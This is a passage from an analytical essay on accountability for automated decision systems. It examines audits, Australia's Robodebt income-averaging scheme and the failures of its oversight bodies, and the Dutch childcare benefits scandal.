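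Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit seems to have been honest, but it lacked the last part of Bovens's definition of accountability, the possibility of consequences. Facebook commissioned it from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer, who wrote 89 critical pages and called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook then said it would adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them.

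Goodman and Trehu want every audit to have a specified auditor, scope, purpose and method. Publishing these details would let outsiders check them. They note that financial auditing took a long time to become a profession with common standards, and that independent audits became routine in the United States only after the laws that followed the 1929 crash. Even a published audit can mislead if readers assume it covered everything important, so the auditor should state prominently in the report what was not examined. The company should also have to respond to each finding by a fixed date.

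### Robodebt

Most of these arguments can be tested on Robodebt, a largely automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from people who often owed nothing. Almost every kind of intermediary encountered it. The account below draws mainly on the overview from the report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, as reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). All amounts are in Australian dollars.

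The Department of Human Services made the payments and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

#### Income averaging

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly over the period the employer gave, often the whole year.

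Suppose a man is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. He then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The tax office records $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, an income of $1,000 would have entitled him to only $50.

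- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: $500 − $50 = $450
- Debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850
- Debt with the scheme's 10 percent penalty: $6,435

A person who owed nothing still had to prove it. The system applied averaging if they didn't reply, if their reply didn't explain the difference, or if they only confirmed the correct yearly total. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. By late January 2017, the department had based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

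#### Staff and lawyers

Staff had previously used the same tax data to choose about 20,000 cases a year for review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay details. An officer who did this for the man in the example would have seen that his job began after his benefit ended.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the expected savings depended on leaving the officers out of the process. The department omitted the compliance team's phone number from its letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department went ahead anyway, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week.

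In late 2014, before the scheme started, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a February 2015 briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes. But the version that went to Cabinet in March said no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging.

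Two inquiries explained this differently. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services by saying the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. His portfolio had put forward 51 budget proposals, and the anti-corruption commission reasoned that a minister under such pressure had to rely on departments to say whether a proposal needed legislation. This is a reasonable description of how cabinets work, but it is also a good example of the problem of many hands, because Cabinet relied on the minister, who relied on his department, which relied partly on the officials who wanted the scheme.

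#### The tribunal

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The law required Social Services to consider relevant tribunal decisions. Human Services disagreed with these rulings and should have referred them to Social Services, which could have appealed for a more authoritative ruling. Instead, it corrected each person's debt as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers were unlikely to learn about them.

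In *Don't feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*, Bill Shorten, later the minister responsible for government services, counts 4,339 appeals to the tribunal, about one for every 90 people who eventually received refunds. Most people would have struggled to write a good appeal because the debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated.

#### The Ombudsman

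By the end of 2016, newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had told the government that averaging produced wrong results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. It received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer given to the Parliament of Australia.

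Social Services first gave the Ombudsman's office a new legal opinion, which said that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. When the office asked for earlier advice, the department supplied the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

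Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published his report in April 2017. He criticised the system's usability, transparency, planning and testing, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017). But he also found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. Glenn's staff doubted the department's legal argument, and a draft raised the question of legality, but the final version left it out. He told the Royal Commission that he could not reach a clear view either way. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission replied that he could have sought outside legal advice or at least kept the draft's passage on legality. In InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023),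 Glenn accepts that he should have referred the department to a tribunal.

Glenn could have told readers that the scheme's legality was an open question without deciding it himself. Some caution was understandable, because an ombudsman who wrongly calls a scheme unlawful will lose credibility. But ministers and officials spent the next two years citing his report as proof that the scheme was legal, and the Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good". The office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it not to mention the issue in its follow-up report. That report welcomed "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

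This was audit-washing even though Human Services neither chose nor paid the Ombudsman. The office relied on the two departments for documents and explanations, and Human Services staff had a good deal of input into the 2017 report. Publishing the report made things worse because the scheme's defenders could quote it.

#### Two test cases

Other warnings also had no effect. The department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help improve the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent a draft opinion that the law didn't permit this kind of averaging. Nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it.

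Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two women's cases to the Federal Court in 2019, beginning with Madeleine Masterton's. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging her income could not establish her debt. The Department of Human Services could have defended averaging and let the court rule on it. Instead, it recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case. That approach had worked well enough with individuals who won at the tribunal. But the department's lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

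By then Deanna Amato's case was also under way. In November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. A few days later the government settled Amato's case and consented to a declaration that averaged income could not establish her debt. The scheme had continued through nearly three years of public criticism, but averaging ended about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice.

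#### Refunds and settlements

The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action the same month. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on part of it, and the government promised refunds. It settled the case that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

| Date | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| From May 2020 | Refunds to about 381,000 people | $746 million |
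| From May 2020 | Debts written off | $1.751 billion |
| June 2021 | Court approved the first class action settlement | $112 million |
| June 2026 | Court approved a second settlement, agreed in 2025 | $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million in costs |

The second settlement resulted from the Royal Commission, which a new government set up in August 2022 and which obtained more than 958,000 documents. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that the claimants' lawyers agreed to the first settlement without important evidence, and applied to reopen the case after the commission made that evidence public. The government paid without admitting liability.

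The notice proposed fixed payments of $750 to $1,750 for people who had repaid a false debt, and larger individual payments for those who could prove greater harm. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin the individual ones in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait twelve years for compensation. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the inquiry connected the scheme with at least three suicides, so compensation came too late for some people.

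### Who knew, and who could stop it

| | When they had reason to doubt averaging | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers at Social Services | Late 2014 | Advise |
| Senior officials | 2015, though the inquiries disagree about some of them | Halt the scheme, or advise ministers to |
| Welfare groups and recipients | Late 2016 | Complain, campaign or appeal |
| The Ombudsman | Early 2017 | Publish doubts, recommend changes, seek a legal ruling |
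| Tribunal members | From 2017 | Cancel the debt in front of them |
| Ministers | Public warnings from late 2016 | End the scheme |
| The Federal Court | 2019 | Declare a debt invalid in a way the government could not ignore |

For about five years, the people who best understood Robodebt's legal fault could only advise, complain or decide single cases, while those who could end the scheme either didn't know about the fault or had reasons not to ask. The measure that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching, and the officials who passed information up to ministers had promised those savings.

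The department could also keep doubts raised in one case from spreading to others. Suppose 100 people a year win at the tribunal while 100,000 others pay or give in. If the decisions stay unpublished, the department loses 100 debts and keeps the rest, so conceding those cases costs much less than risking a ruling that applies to everyone. Leaving a legal opinion in draft has a similar effect, because officials can go on saying that the law is uncertain.

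The Ombudsman also relied on what the departments said about the law, and the departments and their ministers then relied on the Ombudsman. Someone who read only the official statements in 2018 would have thought that several institutions had examined the scheme and found it lawful, when they had mostly repeated one another.

Robodebt casts doubt on the usual remedies for diffuse responsibility. The departments already had fairly clear duties about tribunal decisions, and Human Services ignored them. The Ombudsman's findings were public. Liability stayed with the government throughout, since it had no outside developer to blame, but taxpayers paid rather than the people who ran the scheme. The same liability might worry a company more, because its owners would lose their own money and could dismiss its managers.

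The scheme also doesn't quite fit Elish's theory. No junior official took the blame, perhaps because the department had removed junior officials from the process. Recipients had to do the compliance officer's work of finding payslips and checking dates, and when they couldn't, the system treated them as debtors. Recipients were therefore both the people nearest the system, who absorbed its failure, and the people it harmed.

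The Ombudsman's report probably prolonged Robodebt, but legal aid lawyers and the courts ended it, and the Royal Commission found the evidence that won people more compensation, so the case does not show that fewer intermediaries would have done better. Oversight of an intermediary also helped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in 2024 not to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. Without that review, there would have been no findings against Withnell and Wilson.

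Those findings also had limited consequences. Both officials had retired. The commission had enough power to get the facts, but it did not refer either official for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation.

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) were meant to link knowledge of the facts more closely with the power to act on them. The commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level decisions, so that one person's win could help others. Departments would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Outside experts could examine the rules built into automated systems, and a new or existing body would have the power to audit those systems. By February 2026 the government said it had carried out the recommendations about the Ombudsman. A duty to help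 would make it easier to discipline an official who withheld a document, but it would not make an ombudsman publish doubts that were awkward to raise.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration also demanded money from people who often owed little or nothing. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay childcare benefits in full over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the fee. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, software scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and selected some for staff to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff weren't told why an application had received a high score. Unlike most of Robodebt, the Dutch system had human reviewers, but they had little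 basis for disagreeing with the software.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the Dutch tax administration, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and a few journalists spent years putting the facts together. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

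The Dutch ombudsman did better than the Australian one. In August 2017 he published a report on about 230 families whose benefits the tax administration had stopped. He identified much of the problem and called the families' treatment unfair, but he could only recommend compensation, and the administration took more than two years to pay them.

The courts don't fit the pattern, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had both the parents' files and the power to overturn the demands. It still upheld the demands for years because it read the law as requiring full repayment even when a parent had made a small mistake. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation, although parliament had not changed the law, and it later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.
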